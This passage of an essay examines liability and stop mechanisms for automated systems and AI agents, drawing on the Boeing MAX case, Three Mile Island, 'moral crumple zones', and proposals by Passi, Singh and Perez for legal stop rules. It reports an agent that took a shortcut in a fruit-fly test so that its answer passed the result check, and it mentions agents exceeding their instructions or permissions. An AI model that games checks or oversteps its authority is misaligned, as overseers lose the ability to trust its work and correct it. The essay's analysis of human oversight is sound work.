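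The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The cost could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's supplier.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment, require human approval at important points, and keep specific people accountable. It also advises them to tell users what the agent can do and which data it can reach, and to train people who work with it. This advice is closer to an authority record than anything in the US bill, but it is voluntary.

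### What Boeing had to answer for

The criminal case over the 737 MAX shows how narrow liability for non-disclosure can be. In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. They alleged that two of its technical pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS could act at much lower speeds than the FAA's training specialists believed, and deceived the specialists about it. The FAA then left MCAS out of its report on pilot training.

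The offence was therefore deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors described the failure to tell pilots about MCAS as a consequence of that deception, and it was not a crime in itself. If Boeing had told the FAA everything and the FAA had still agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual, this charge would have had no basis. The 2020 Act now covers that situation.

Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay just over $2.5 billion. About $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for relatives of the people who died. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, just under a tenth of the total.

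Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. As the acquittal illustrates, it can be hard to punish individuals for non-disclosure in a large company, because the person who speaks to the regulator may not know what changed.

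Later that year, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the people who died were victims of Boeing's crime. He found that they would not have died without the crime, because the FAA would have required more rigorous training. None of the crews on the three flights with a false reading had received such training, so those flights are not evidence for or against his finding.

In 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to prevent further violations. The company agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, the government agreed to drop the charge under a new deal worth about $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, almost five years after it began, although he doubted that this served the public interest. Relatives asked a federal appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

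Boeing also accepted liability for compensation in the main civil case over Flight 302. In 2022 it paid $200 million to settle the SEC's allegations that it had misled investors about the MAX's safety after the first crash, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### The moral crumple zone

When an override fails, the operator is usually the last person who touched the controls, and so the easiest to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

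One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators relied on a misleading reading that suggested there was plenty. They shut off pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident much worse.

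Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. The president's commission on the accident criticized the plant's management and control room, but also wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. The commission thus treated the operators' mistake as separate from the missing indicator, which was a large part of the reason they made it.

The Uber crash in Tempe fits this pattern less closely, because the operator could have watched the road and knew that this was her job. An operator who has never heard of the agent does not have that duty. The NTSB criticized both Uber and the operator, but only the operator faced a criminal charge. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

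Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, extend the argument to AI agents. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT, it assured users that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh quote this assurance and reply that a person can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can observe what it is doing and have real control over it. In the products they observed, developers had put most of their effort into pause buttons and approval requests and less into helping users understand and observe the agent, partly because a button is easier to build. Users therefore risk becoming "liability sponges", who are held responsible for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

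Their evidence comes partly from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the group, and its answer happened to fall within the permitted range. Researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. This is good evidence that specialists can miss a fault when they check only the result, but it does not show how often employers or courts blame users for such faults. Claims about that are still mostly predictions.

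### The case for holding operators and deployers responsible

Operators are often the only people in a position to act, and they have a reason to pay attention if they expect to answer for an accident. If every failure counted as the designer's fault, an operator could neglect the job without consequences. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, reported a buoy he had not seen. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident and made it more severe.

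The argument is stronger for deployers, the organisations that put an agent into use. They choose which accounts it can use, whether it must ask for approval, and who supervises it. The supplier often cannot see these choices. Amazon made a similar point about Kiro when it blamed the outage on an engineer's excessive permissions. Deployers also gain from the agent's work, so it is reasonable for them to bear some of its costs. If suppliers had to pay for every mistake their customers' settings allowed, they might sell only agents too restricted to be useful.

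The SEC took this approach with Knight Capital, penalizing the firm rather than the technician who missed a server. The penalty fell on the party that can prevent the next failure by adding a second check, which a technician usually can't order.

But a deployer can manage only what it can find out about. PocketOS could have checked what its credential allowed. It would be harder to blame a company for an agent that arrived in a software update without notice, especially when many developers publish little about their agents' safety and controls. Holding operators responsible also improves their behaviour only where they could have acted differently. The threat of punishment might have made the Uber operator put down her phone, but it could not have helped the captain of Flight 751, who did not know that a computer was moving his lever.

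Passi and Singh would keep people in the oversight job, but they want employers to assign it only to those with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. They also want employers to secure access to the agent's records after an incident. An employer that had done both would have a much better case for holding a careless operator responsible.

### Who may stop an agent, and who pays for a wrongful stop

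Operators also need permission to use the control. A pilot in command may break US flight rules when an emergency demands immediate action, so the pilot doesn't have to ask the airline before overriding an autopilot. An employee who sees a colleague's agent deleting files may not have that right or know whom to ask.

Perez argues that lawmakers have focused on providing a way to stop AI systems and neglected the rules for stopping them. A law on stopping a system must specify what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The United States has no federal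 law of this kind.

Two language models from different laboratories also classified about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm for the article. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, incidents involving agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the agent, while those involving economic and social harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional one. The 80% is probably too high for AI in general, because a stop that prevents all harm leaves nothing to report. The split between technical and legal obstacles is more useful, and suggests that a new legal power would not by itself have stopped most of the agents.

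An override can also fail when people have a clear right to stop the machine and a working button to do it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his clothing caught and tightened around his throat. Anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button, but for more than 20 minutes nobody did, and he died ten days later. Perez points out that stopping an escalator without cause can injure the people on it.

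Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Stopping an agent in one place may leave its work running in another, as happened when a bot had already sent technicians out on the road. The authorities would have emergency power to order a halt through the infrastructure that agents run on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need to make decisions. Organisations would also need fallbacks that do not depend on AI, in case the stop fails.

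The power to halt an AI system can also do harm. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore the public one until 1 July. The company argued that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known. Because the order was an export-control measure, no law designed for stopping AI set out what evidence the government needed or how access should resume.

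Perez says the law has to assign responsibility for wrongful stops, as well as for stops that fail or come too late. US federal courts already have a rule for a similar problem. A party that asks for a temporary order halting someone's activity must normally put up money first, and the other side can claim from it if the order proves unjustified. This rule discourages careless requests, and it suits a dispute between two companies that have lawyers and can wait a few days.

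Penalizing operators for needless stops would be a poor rule when they have only seconds to act. Disconnecting Knight's order router would have delayed legitimate trades, and a technician who expected to pay for those delays, or lose a job over them, would have had good reason to keep looking for the fault instead. The organisation that deploys the agent can absorb the cost of an occasional needless stop far more easily than the operator can. Without waiting for a new law, it can promise in the authority record that nobody will be penalized for pressing Pause in good faith.
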